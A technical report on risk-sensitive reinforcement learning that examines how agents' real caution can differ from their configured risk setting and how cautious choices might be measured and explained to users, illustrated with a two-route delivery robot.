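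When Schneider and colleagues set their parameter outside the training range, however, the robot remained stable and became even more cautious or even bolder. But they trained only one network for each version of their method in the risk-setting tests, and the boat results show how much two similar networks can differ at an untrained level. Until there is more evidence, a designer who offers a slider should test the agent at each marked position and limit the slider to the range that passed.

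## Does the setting match the agent's real attitude?

An interface that displays an agent's risk level usually copies it from the configuration, so it shows what the designer asked for. But learning can make an agent cautious without a cautious setting, as with the bandit agent that turned out slightly risk-averse despite a neutral setting. It can also leave an agent reckless even though the designer asked for caution.

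### Caution that nobody programmed

One of the simplest learning rules, ε-greedy, keeps a running average of what each option has paid. It picks the option with the best average with probability 1 − ε, and a random option with probability ε. Nothing in the rule refers to risk. Yet Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that it becomes completely risk-averse under three conditions:

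- The exploration probability ε falls towards zero over time, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. Setting ε to 1/t in round t is one way to do this.
- One option always pays the same amount, and no other option has a higher average.
- The payoffs of every other option follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its average. (The result also holds for a lever that wins or loses 1 with equal probability.)

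The probability that the agent picks the fixed payment then approaches 1, even if the risky options have exactly the same average.

The cause is a bias in what the agent samples. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. While the risky lever's running average is above zero, the agent pulls it almost every time, so the average changes quickly and eventually drops below zero. After that, the agent pulls it only in occasional random rounds, so the average can stay low for a very long time. With ε fixed at 0.02, the agent pulls the risky lever 99 times as often when its average is above zero as when it is below. Late in training, the chance that it picks this lever is about 10% rather than 50%, and this chance shrinks further as ε decreases.

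The delivery robot can get stuck in the same way, even though its short route is better on average. If its first trip on the short route ends in an accident, its estimate for that route is −30, and it needs ten safe trips to raise the estimate above the long route's 6. With ε = 0.02, it tries the short route about once in 100 deliveries, so those ten trips take about 1,000 deliveries even if no further accident happens. A lucky start does much less harm, because the robot keeps using the short route and soon learns about the accidents.

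Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases their theorem covers. It persisted when the risky payoffs were lopsided. When none of the good options was completely safe, the agent still leaned towards the less risky ones. The agent also spent a long time avoiding a lever that paid between −1 and 1.2, even though that lever averaged 0.1 more than the safe one. Haupt and Narayanan worry about lending in particular, because an algorithm that refuses applicants with variable repayment records collects little evidence that could show the refusals were mistaken.

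Two corrections restore risk neutrality. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option, so rarely chosen options count for more. This works for two options with equal average payoffs, provided the agent explores enough. Dividing by the full probability removes the bias from the estimates, but in simulation it made the agent risk-seeking. The other correction adds a bonus to options the agent has rarely tried, and it works for any number of options if the bonus is large enough. A designer might adjust either correction to speed up learning without realising that it also changes the agent's risk attitude.

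### Pessimism in common algorithms

Many robots learn with actor-critic algorithms, which train an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the return from each action. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those the critic overrates, so the estimates drift upwards. Two popular algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), limit this drift by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

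For two estimates Q₁ and Q₂, the lower one is

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The last term is the standard deviation of the pair. If the critics' estimates for an action are 9 and 7, the agent values it at 7, which is their average, 8, minus a penalty of 1. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) shows that this is approximately a certainty equivalent under exponential utility. The match is loose because the paper's approximation deducts a multiple of the variance, not the standard deviation, so no single β fits both small and large disagreements. Taking the lower of two equally trusted estimates is also exactly CVaR at α = 0.5, applied to the critics' estimates instead of the possible returns. A designer who picks SAC therefore builds in some caution, even without changing any risk setting.

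This caution responds to disagreement between the critics rather than to danger itself. If both critics have correctly learned that the short route averages 8, there is no penalty, and the robot takes the route despite its accidents. If they disagree about a harmless road that the robot hardly knows, the robot may avoid it. Nauman and Cygan's own algorithm has two actors, a bold one that explores during training and a cautious one for evaluation, so someone who watched the agent train would misjudge how it behaves afterwards.

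A newer algorithm builds in caution about chance instead. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses a single critic to predict the average and spread of each one-step learning target, then deducts a multiple of the spread from the average. The deduction is still mainly meant to prevent overestimation. But in a simple navigation task, agents with a larger deduction went around a danger zone that agents with a smaller one crossed. Özalp trained only one agent per setting, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

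A simulated hopping robot scored highest when the deduction used a multiple of 0.5, the largest Özalp tried, while a simulated moon lander scored highest with no deduction. A designer who tuned the multiple for the highest score would end up with a cautious hopper and a neutral lander without making a decision about risk in either case.

### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be cautious because the world is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent has learned too little about the world (epistemic uncertainty). More experience reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

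Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a set of possible environments and a probability for each. One of their objectives applies a utility curve to every possible return and then averages over everything. The other works out the average return within each environment first, and applies the curve only to those averages:

(1/β) ln Σ p(m) exp(β × average return in environment m),

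where p(m) is the probability of environment m. Chance within an environment disappears into its average, so a negative β makes the agent cautious only about which environment it is in.

Suppose the delivery robot does not know how dangerous the short route is. With probability 0.9 the route is perfectly safe, and with probability 0.1 half of all trips end in an accident. The chance of an accident on the next trip is still 5%, and the average return is still 8. The table shows how much the robot values the short route at β = −0.1. The long route is worth 6.

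| What the robot knows | Cautious about all uncertainty | Cautious only about ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| The accident rate is 5% | −3.0 | 8.0 |
| The route may be safe or dangerous | −3.0 | 5.1 |
| The same, after one safe trip | 1.2 | 7.1 |

The robot that is cautious only about ignorance avoids the uncertain route at first, but switches to it after one safe trip. If it already knew that the accident rate was 5%, a safe trip would change neither value. In the table, a safe trip raises the value of the first objective from −3.0 to 1.2, so that objective responds to both kinds of uncertainty, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to chance.

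Caution about ignorance disappears once the agent is sure which environment it is in, because only one average is left. But the robot can learn this only by taking the short route, which its caution makes it avoid. In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's grid experiment, the cautious agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, apart from a minor difference in the number of falls, while the bold agents explored too much. In their second experiment, on financial options, the agents' behavior did not match their settings. The agent with the mildest caution, β = −0.001, was overly cautious, while those at −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary neutral agent.

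A cautious setting can also be useless when the agent knows too little about the risks. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this with a simulated car that can cross a hazard or take a detour. Each hazard cell has a crash probability of 1.2%, so crossing twelve of them ends in a crash about 13.5% of the time. The average return is 169.4 for crossing the hazard and 164 for the detour. After eight observations of a cell, the chance that none was a crash is about 91%, so most cells look perfectly safe. A risk-averse agent that relied on these estimates alone drove into the hazard while it had few observations, because CVaR cannot protect against crashes that are missing from the estimated distribution. An agent that also allowed for the worst plausible crash rates stayed safe at every amount of data.

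The two kinds of caution need different explanations. A robot might avoid a road because "about one trip in 20 on this road ends in an accident", which stays true however often it drives there. It might also avoid the road because "there have been too few trips on this road to know how safe it is". More trips should change that, so the owner also learns what would help. None of these studies tested such explanations on users.

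### Why the tail is hard to measure

Estimates of rare losses are unreliable even in a familiar environment. If an accident happens on one trip in 1,000, a test of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no accidents. The measured return would then be 10 on every trip, and the measured CVaR would be 10 at every risk level. Training has the same problem, because an agent that optimises CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes learns from about ten episodes in a batch of 10,000.

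Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, makes use of moderately bad outcomes as well. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, choose a threshold u, fit a standard curve to the losses above it and extend the curve into the far tail. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means that extreme losses are more common. In the simplest case, ξ = 0, the average loss in the tail is

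u + σ(1 + ln s),

where s is the fraction of losses above u divided by the fraction in the tail. If 5% of losses exceed u and the tail is the worst 0.1%, then s is 50 and the estimate is u + 4.9σ. With ξ = 0.4, it would be u + 17.4σ. The method therefore replaces some of the uncertainty about rare losses with uncertainty about the shape of the curve. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm returns to ordinary CVaR.

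Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to hedge a financial option, which means trading the underlying asset to offset losses on the option. Rare price jumps could make these losses very large. One network used ordinary CVaR and the other used the new estimate, both for the worst 0.1% of outcomes. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the networks were nearly indistinguishable, with the same average hedging error of −1.31, where positive errors are losses. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average error was 17.49 with ordinary CVaR and 10.03 with the new estimate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not mean an equal reduction in overall risk, since such paths are rare. Still, two networks with the same risk setting behaved quite differently in extreme markets, and the large test on ordinary paths did not show this.

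Another approach is to train the agent so that a small test predicts its worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, start from a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues (2025). This method scores each test case by how close the agent came to failure, fits a line to the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to predict the worst score among the number of cases expected in use. The forecast can be far too low if the agent encounters a rare kind of case in use that the test lacked. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum examined.

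One training method repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for later use. It then adjusts the agent to reduce the forecast's error, ignoring adjustments that would do so by raising a task's risk score. The experiment used a gridworld in which about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually contained no such layouts, while a later set of 1,920 contained about three.

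The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to maximise its return did as well, reducing it by a factor of 15. The new method was ahead only after Schwarzer and Niekum also used the training tasks to correct the forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for return training. It was clearly better in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, reducing the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for direct training against leaks.

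This gridworld is deterministic, so its worst outcomes come from unusual layouts rather than bad luck on a familiar one. The main tasks were also artificial, and the tests used only new examples of the kinds of task the agents had trained on. A forecast's success on layouts with traps is little evidence that it would work for a danger absent from both training and testing.

### Can behaviour reveal the attitude?

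If the setting is unreliable, an observer might try to infer the risk attitude from the agent's choices, as psychologists do with people. In their 2021 work on the three forms of CVaR, Gagne and Dayan also reanalysed the choices of 792 people in the two-step task. In each of 200 rounds, a person chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one pair of coloured squares 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. The person then chose a square and received either a reward or nothing. The chance of a reward drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

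Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to each person's choices. One compared the options by their estimated averages, and the other by their CVaR at a personal risk level α. The CVaR model fitted 40.2% of the people better after a penalty for its two extra parameters. The average improvement was small (a score of 368.8 against 371.5, where lower is better), but the improvement was substantial for many of that 40.2%, and many of them had an estimated α below 0.2, which is strongly risk-averse.

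Under the risk-neutral model, the participants' caution had been attributed to other causes. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with a simulated agent that has chosen option A several times when A stops paying. A neutral agent switches to B on trial 10. Cautious agents with α at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switch on trials 11, 12 and 13, because they know less about B than about A. To an observer who assumes neutrality, the delay looks like habit or slow learning. When Gagne and Dayan fitted a neutral model to simulated cautious agents, the estimates included habits that the agents did not have and learning rates that were too low. The human data still showed some habit after they allowed for caution.

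To check the method, they simulated choices with known values of α and then estimated α from those choices. The rank correlation between the true and recovered values was 0.71, so the method usually put agents in roughly the right order of caution, but with many mistakes. The test was favourable because they used the same model to generate the choices and to estimate α. Their α also mixes caution about chance with caution about ignorance, since the spread in the model comes from uncertainty about the reward probabilities.

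An observer can also confuse caution with different values. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) raises this problem for robots that learn what people want from their choices. It proposes modeling risk sensitivity separately, but nobody has yet validated this approach on people. The same confusion can arise when people observe the delivery robot. If it takes the long route, an observer who assumes it is risk-neutral must conclude that its penalty for an accident is more than 70, not 30. The observer can't tell from that one choice whether the robot is cautious or has a harsher penalty for accidents.

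A different choice can distinguish a risk-averse robot from a risk-neutral one with a large penalty for accidents. Suppose the robot must choose between a guaranteed reward of 6 and an even chance of 20 or nothing, with no possibility of an accident. A risk-neutral robot takes the gamble, which averages 10, whatever its penalty for accidents. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25 takes the guaranteed 6.

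### Choice tests with known odds

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, give language models tests of this kind. A model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers repeat each choice 50 times to find the certainty equivalent. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral.

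They also changed details that should make no difference. For Claude Opus 5, showing the payments together or one at a time moved the certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens. For three other 2026 models, none of the changes moved it by more than 0.2 tokens. Testing with a single wording could therefore give a misleading result for one model and a reliable one for another.

Such tests can also check whether training achieved its target. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards a specific degree of caution, at which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. One model learned to prefer the cautious options in the main tests, but it was too cautious every time on gambles where the target agent would be close to indifferent. Measuring the strength of a risk attitude, and not just its direction, therefore requires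 gambles near the point where the agent switches from one option to the other.

Tests with known odds still have limits. Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50-50 lotteries, although rare disasters matter more for safety. They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

### Combining the evidence

An audit could combine the agent's setting, choice tests with known odds, and measured tails. Nobody has tested this combination, but the delivery robot example shows how it might work. Suppose the robot's setting is fixed CVaR at α = 0.25. It should then value the short route at 2.

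1. **Record the setting and the training method.** The record should include the form of CVaR, the exploration rule and any pessimism in the critics.
2. **Offer choices near the predicted switching point.** The auditor lets the robot practise on the short route in a simulator until its estimates settle, then varies the return of the long route around 2. If the robot switches at 4, it behaves as if α were about 0.33. Repeating the test on an unfamiliar road with the same odds would show how much caution comes from ignorance.
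3. **Measure the tail and report the number of trips.** After 1,000 trips without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The measured CVaR at α = 0.01 would be 10, but the true value could be as low as −2.

If the results differ, the difference helps to locate the fault. If the robot makes the wrong choices even when it has learned the odds, training did not produce the risk attitude specified by the setting. If it chooses correctly in the simulator but has too many accidents on the road, its estimates of the real dangers are probably wrong, and lowering α may not help.

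## What can be shown from the agent's own estimates?

An audit takes time and requires a simulator, but a user standing beside a robot wants to know immediately why it turned left. A distributional agent already estimates the possible returns of every action before it picks one, so a designer could display those estimates to the user.

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, argue that a truthful explanation should describe the possible consequences of a decision in advance, take into account the risk attitudes of the people involved, and admit the limits of the agent's knowledge and computing power. They note that most research assumes risk neutrality because it is the easiest case to compute. They also worry about dishonest explainers. For example, a bank that refused a loan because of illegally obtained data could give the customer a different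 reason that fits everything the customer knows.

The examples are versions of the shortest-path problem. If every road has a fixed length, there is no risk to explain, and the explanation can be the shortest path, a list of the next best ones and a proof. If the journey involves chance, a program simulates it many times from the current position. The user sees a map of how often the simulated journeys used each road, along with the distribution of journey lengths, its shape and its risk measures. The program can repeat this for a different first step so the user can compare the two.

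For the delivery robot, 1,000 simulated trips by the short route would give about 950 deliveries and 50 accidents, and 1,000 trips by the long route would all return 6. In their examples with several agents, Krajna and colleagues also suggest showing how the decision depends on the risk attitude. For a robot that maximises CVaR, a strip under the plot could be marked "long route" for α below 0.5 and "short route" above it. A user could then see how close the current α is to the level at which the route changes.

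This position paper sketches the displays but does not build them or test them with users. User studies are uncommon in the field. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 238 works that deal directly with explaining such agents, and only 55 included a user study.

Saulières also describes a simpler display, which shows the best, worst and most probable sequences of events after an action. Krajna and colleagues think this is roughly what people want to know. But a risk display also has to include probabilities. For the short route, the three returns would be 10, −30 and 10 whether the accident rate was 0.1% or 40%, although the average return would fall from almost 10 at the lower rate to −6 at the higher.

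### Plotting the return distribution

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, came close to building what Krajna and colleagues describe. Their agent learns the return distribution of each action and gives the action a score,

U = w × average return + (1 − w) × tail value.

The paper calls the weight α, but this report uses w because the weight is not a risk level. The tail value can be VaR or CVaR, and the experiments used VaR at 10% with a w of 0.5. For each action, the paper's plot shows the learned distribution and marks the average, the tail value and U. The agent picks the action with the highest U, so a reader can check the choice by comparing those marks.

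Théate and Ernst tested the agent on three small grids. On one, a safe goal gave a reward of about 0.3, while a risky goal gave about 1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 otherwise. An ordinary agent chose the risky goal and had an average return of 0.3, with a tail value of −1.246. The risk-sensitive agent chose the safe goal and had an average return of 0.1, with a tail value of −0.126.

On another grid, with a trap and some wind, the two agents had almost the same average return (0.347 and 0.333) but very different tail values (−1.03 and 0.018). A chart of average returns would not have shown this difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 introduction to the field, makes the same general point about actions with equal averages and different risks.

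Here are the numbers that such a plot would mark for the delivery robot, with w = 0.5:

| Route | Average | Tail value | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with VaR at 10% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Short, with CVaR at 10% | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| Long, with either | 6 | 6 | 6 |

VaR again misses the accidents, so a user would see a reassuring mark at 10. The robot would take the short route with VaR, whereas it takes the long one with CVaR. VaR did not cause this problem in the grid with the two goals, because the bad outcome there had a probability of 25%, well above the 10% level.

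*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a spacecraft-inspection agent that learns K quantiles for each action, at the probabilities (k − ½)/K for k from 1 to K, and computes its risk-adjusted score directly from them. A display could draw these quantiles as dots, which would show how many values there are and exactly which numbers went into the score.

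But if the delivery robot used nine values, the lowest would be the quantile at 5.6%, just above the accident rate, so all nine dots for the short route would lie at 10 and the accidents would be missing from both the plot and the score. With eleven values, one dot would lie at −30, which would make the accident rate look like 9% and give an average of 6.4. With twenty values, both numbers would be correct. To represent an accident that happens on one trip in 1,000, the agent would need more than 500 values.

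### What a lay reader could misread

On a screen, the twenty-dot version would have one row for each route. The short route's row would show nineteen dots stacked at 10 and one far to the left at −30, with three vertical lines marking the average at 8, the CVaR at −10 and the score at −1. The long route's row would show all the dots and lines at 6.

None of the three lines on the short row marks a return that the robot can get. The worst possible return is −30, but a reader could easily mistake the line at −10 for it, or think that a tenth of trips return −10. The average trip returns 8, although the score of −1 looks like a forecast of a small loss.

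Another danger is what *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) calls the deterministic construal error, in which viewers ignore the uncertainty in a graphic and read it as a definite statement. Someone might take the stack of dots at 10 to mean that a return of 10 is certain, then conclude after an accident that the display was wrong. Replacing the dots with a bar from −30 to 10 would probably be more misleading, because people often assume that every value in an error bar is equally likely, and no trip by the short route returns anything between −30 and 10. Even experts misread some graphics that show uncertainty.

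Whether to draw a line at the average may deserve the most thought. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that people tend to remember the average and ignore the spread, and suggests plotting individual outcomes without the average. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared intervals, density curves, dot plots and animated outcomes, each with and without a line at the average. The hypothesis was that the line would make people discount uncertainty.

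Leaving out the average, though, hides what an agent loses by being cautious. The cautious robot gives up 2 points per trip by taking the long route, but a user cannot see this without the average of 8. One option would be to show the dots first and the average only on request. None of these works tested a plot of an agent's returns on the agent's users.

### Does the plot match the choice and the outcomes?

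A chart of the two averages, 8 and 6, would make the cautious robot look broken, because it picks the route with the lower average. Showing the full distribution is better but still doesn't show the robot's attitude to risk. A neutral robot and a cautious one that have both learned the accident rate would show identical dots for a single delivery and then take different routes. The dots are the robot's estimate of what may happen, and its attitude to risk is how it weights them. So the display also needs the risk level and the resulting score for each action.

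Even that display may not be enough to explain the choices of an agent with precommitted CVaR, because they also depend on past rewards. For the robot that makes two deliveries a day, the dots for the afternoon trip are the same whatever happened in the morning. The display would also need a line at the return still needed to reach the daily target, which is 6 after a morning delivery or 46 after an accident. A user could then see that the long route always reaches 6 and that no route reaches 46.

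The return distribution for a rejected action normally assumes that the agent takes that one action and then goes back to its own policy, so it doesn't show users the results of an entirely different plan.

The estimates may also be inaccurate. Théate and Ernst found their learned distributions accurate, but they judged this by eye. The curves kept separate peaks for good and bad outcomes, which is encouraging because the tail value depends on the lower peak, but this does not show that the peak has the right size.

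Small errors matter much more in the tail than in the average, as Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn about agents that learn from recorded data. We can work out how much more for the short route. If the accident probability is p and α is at least p, the average return is 10 − 40p and

CVaR = 10 − 40p/α.

An error in p changes CVaR by 1/α times as much as it changes the average. If the robot estimates p at 4% instead of 5%, its average is off by 0.4, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is off by 4.

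A designer can check for such errors by adding measured returns to the plot in a second colour, discounted in the same way as the estimates. If the dots imply one accident in 20 trips and the robot has had 20 accidents in its last 200 trips, the user should distrust the display. The plot would still accurately explain the robot's mistaken decision, because the robot based that decision on the same estimates.

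### One sentence instead of a plot

A robot can also summarize its estimates in a verbal label, and researchers have tested this with people. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated each task 100 times and compared the distribution of rewards with a threshold. The user then read a sentence with one of five labels, from very bad to very good, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

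That study fixed the threshold at 0, but a user could in principle set it, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two options. With a threshold of 0, the delivery robot's long route always succeeds, so it gets the best label. With a threshold of 7, the long route always fails and the short route succeeds on 95% of trips, so the short route gets the better label. The sentence does not mention the threshold, so a user could not tell why the label had changed.

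*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an experiment with similar reports, in which 255 online participants supervised simulated doughnut deliveries. They used a map to decide whether to authorise or cancel each delivery, with or without the robot's reports on its own confidence. One group reported slightly higher trust in the robot than the others.

A confidence label describes whether the robot will succeed. A timid robot that picks only easy routes would get high confidence labels, and its users might trust it without realising how much return it gives up. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked roughly 100 people what success rate the robot had reported and whether a failure would surprise them. A test of a risk display would need different questions, such as which route the delivery robot would take if accidents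 became half as common.

### What a saliency map highlights

A saliency map marks the parts of the agent's input that most influence its decision, usually as bright patches on an image, whereas a return plot shows predicted results. *Mean-variance Based Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Attention* (Kim, Lee and Woo, 2022) applies this idea to an agent that moves around a two-dimensional space and trades off average return against variance. The agent's network has an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of the input, and the map shows the relative influence of these parts. Kim and colleagues report that the maps make the agent interpretable at different levels of risk sensitivity.

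The delivery robot can illustrate how a map might change with the setting. Suppose its input includes the accident probability p of the short route. Its mean-variance score for that route is

(10 − 40p) − λ × 1600p(1 − p).

The influence of p is the slope of this score, which is −40 − 1440λ at p = 0.05. The slope is −40 for a neutral robot (λ = 0) and −112 for a cautious one (λ = 0.05). If brightness is proportional to the size of the slope, the accident reading is 2.8 times as bright for the cautious robot as for the neutral one.

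A bright accident reading on the map shows that the danger affects the robot's decision, but not whether it makes the route more or less attractive. The cautious robot's map fits the intuition that a cautious agent pays more attention to danger, but the neutral robot's map also highlights the accident reading, because accidents lower the average. A variance-seeking robot, with λ at about −0.106, has a slope of about +112. Its map is as bright as the cautious robot's, even though a higher accident rate makes the route more attractive to it.

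People readily infer more than a saliency map shows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had supported with saliency maps. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One popular claim concerned *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a map showed a bright patch around the tunnel, which people took as a sign that the agent had learned to aim there.

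Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the game. In one version they mirrored the bricks, so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in another they also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent was looking for tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. The patch did not keep its pattern or strength in either version. They recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses, which researchers then need to test.

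*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) reports a more favourable result. The researchers blurred or otherwise disturbed small parts of the image to see where the agent's decisions changed, and these places corresponded well with its attention map. This suggests that attention maps can correctly show where an agent is sensitive. It does not settle why the agent is sensitive there, which the *Breakout* maps failed to show. Progress since then has been slow. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most studies still inspect a few maps by eye, typically from a single agent.

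A good test for risk would change the spread of returns while keeping the average the same. Suppose the accident rate on the short route falls to 2.5% while the return after an accident falls to −70. The average is still 8, but the variance rises from 76 to 156. A risk-neutral robot has no reason to react. A robot with λ = 0.02 lowers its score for the route from about 6.5 to 4.9 and switches to the long one. If the map is meant to show caution, both the highlighted area and the choice should change in a test like this. Kim and colleagues' maps would be natural candidates for it.

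### A cautious trader with a rule book

Some agents propose actions that another component can change, so an explanation has to cover both the proposal and any change to it. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) describes an agent trained to hedge positions linked to the US stock market and its expected volatility. The agent learns return distributions and optimises CVaR, with α falling from about 0.10 to about 0.025 during training. At every step it proposes a trade, and a safety layer checks the trade against fixed rules, such as limits on borrowing, short selling and how fast positions may change. If the trade breaks a rule, the layer replaces it with the closest allowed trade.

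When this happens, the system writes an explanation record that lists the rules that applied, the tightest one, how far the final trade is from the proposal, and a reason in plain language. In one template, the reason is that leverage cannot exceed its maximum, so the system reduced the trade. These reasons are reliable in a way that saliency maps are not, because the rules are written down and the calculation that changes the trade also identifies the rule responsible.

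These records explain the layer's actions, but not the agent's caution. If the agent proposes a timid trade that breaks no rule, the layer lets it through and writes no record. Likewise, suppose a rule bans the delivery robot from taking the short route in icy weather. A bold robot that proposes the short route and a cautious one that proposes the long route would both end up driving the long route, but only the bold robot would get a record, which would name the ban.

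Zhang's system logs other quantities as well, and it helps to sort them by what they can explain:

| Log entry | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Difference between proposed and final trade | The layer's intervention |
| Tightest rule | Why the layer intervened |
| Slack (how far the rules had to give way) | Whether the layer could satisfy every rule |
| Scheduled α | The attitude that training aims for |
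| Share of training samples from the tail | Whether training concentrates on bad outcomes as planned |
| Measured average loss in the tail | The combined result of agent and layer |

No log entry explains why the agent proposed a particular trade. To help explain this, the log could also record the estimated average and CVaR of the proposed trade and of one alternative, since the agent already learns return distributions. These estimates would also reflect the layer, because the agent trains with it switched on. For example, a delivery robot that had always trained with an emergency brake might never have seen an accident. It would then estimate the short route at 10 and propose it even at a very cautious setting. Its plots would be wrong as soon as someone removed the brake.

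Zhang separated the effects of the safety layer and the CVaR training in one experiment by putting a risk-neutral agent under the same layer. The hard limits still held, but the worst losses did not systematically improve as they did with the CVaR-trained agent, so that improvement came from the training. Zhang gives only the direction of the changes, and all the markets were synthetic. The layer also guarantees that the limits hold only when it can find a trade that satisfies them all.

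This paper also uses both conventions for α. In training, α is the fraction of worst outcomes, but in the formula for the measured tail loss it is a confidence level. An auditor therefore has to convert a scheduled 0.025 to 0.975 before comparing the two log entries.

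## How can an agent explain why it avoided a risky option?

A customer who sees the delivery robot take the long route will probably ask why it did not take the short one. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing what the agent did with the alternative the user named.

### Comparing simulated consequences

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, worked out how an agent could produce such an answer automatically. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. The method has four steps:

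1. The program turns the user's alternative into a policy. It adds a bonus to the value of each action the user named, just large enough for the agent to prefer it. At a distance d from the current situation, the bonus shrinks by a factor of exp(−(d/σ)²), so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. A model of the environment simulates both policies for a set number of steps.
3. Classifiers translate the simulated situations into concepts such as "next to the forest", and the results into outcomes such as "in a trap", each marked as good or bad.
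4. A sentence template reports the consequences that one policy has and the other lacks.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for this grid, chose the more helpful one in each pair, and said which properties had guided their choice. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and a lot of information to a little. Single-action explanations may have seemed trivial because the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The survey measured only preferences, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

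The method would give the delivery robot's customer a poor answer. When the environment contains chance, the simulation can follow the most probable transition at each step. The most probable trip by the short route is a successful delivery, so the explanation would compare a return of 10 with a return of 6 and leave out accidents. It can leave them out even when an accident is likely. If each of 20 steps has a 5% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one is 64%, but the simulation would still show a safe trip because the most probable result of each step is safe.

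van der Waa and colleagues mention a fuller alternative that keeps all the transitions and their probabilities. But a comparison of expected returns would still make the robot's choice look like a mistake, just as a chart of the two averages does.

### Explaining a trade-off between averages

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, came closer to explaining a detour, and they tested their explanations on people. Their simulated robot delivers packages in a building while trying to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. It explains its plan by describing an alternative, what the alternative would gain and lose, and why the gain is not worth the loss. For example, it might reject a route that is 5 minutes faster because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher.

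All 99 valid participants in the study saw the robot's plan with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half also saw the explanation. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether the plan was the best available at those prices.

The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper misstates this in one place as being 3.8 times more likely to be right. According to its regression, when the plan matched the prices, a typical participant was right about 68% of the time without the explanation and 89% with it. When the robot had planned with different priorities, these figures were 44% and 75%.

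This explanation describes a trade-off between expected amounts rather than a risk attitude, and it would mislead the delivery robot's customer. According to it, the short route's 4-point gain on a normal trip doesn't justify the 0.05 expected accidents it adds. But an accident leaves the robot only 40 points worse off than a delivery, so 0.05 expected accidents lower its average score by 2 points, less than the 4 points gained. A customer who believed the explanation would overestimate the robot's penalty for accidents.

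### A version for cautious agents

To justify a choice that is worse on average, an explanation has to include the tail. Here is how it could look for the robot at α = 0.1. This wording is a construction for the two-route example, and nobody has tested it on users:

> The short route averages 8 points per trip and the long route averages 6. But over the worst tenth of trips, the short route averages −10 and the long route still averages 6. This robot compares routes by their average over the worst tenth of trips, so it takes the long route. If it averaged over more than the worst half of trips, it would take the short route.

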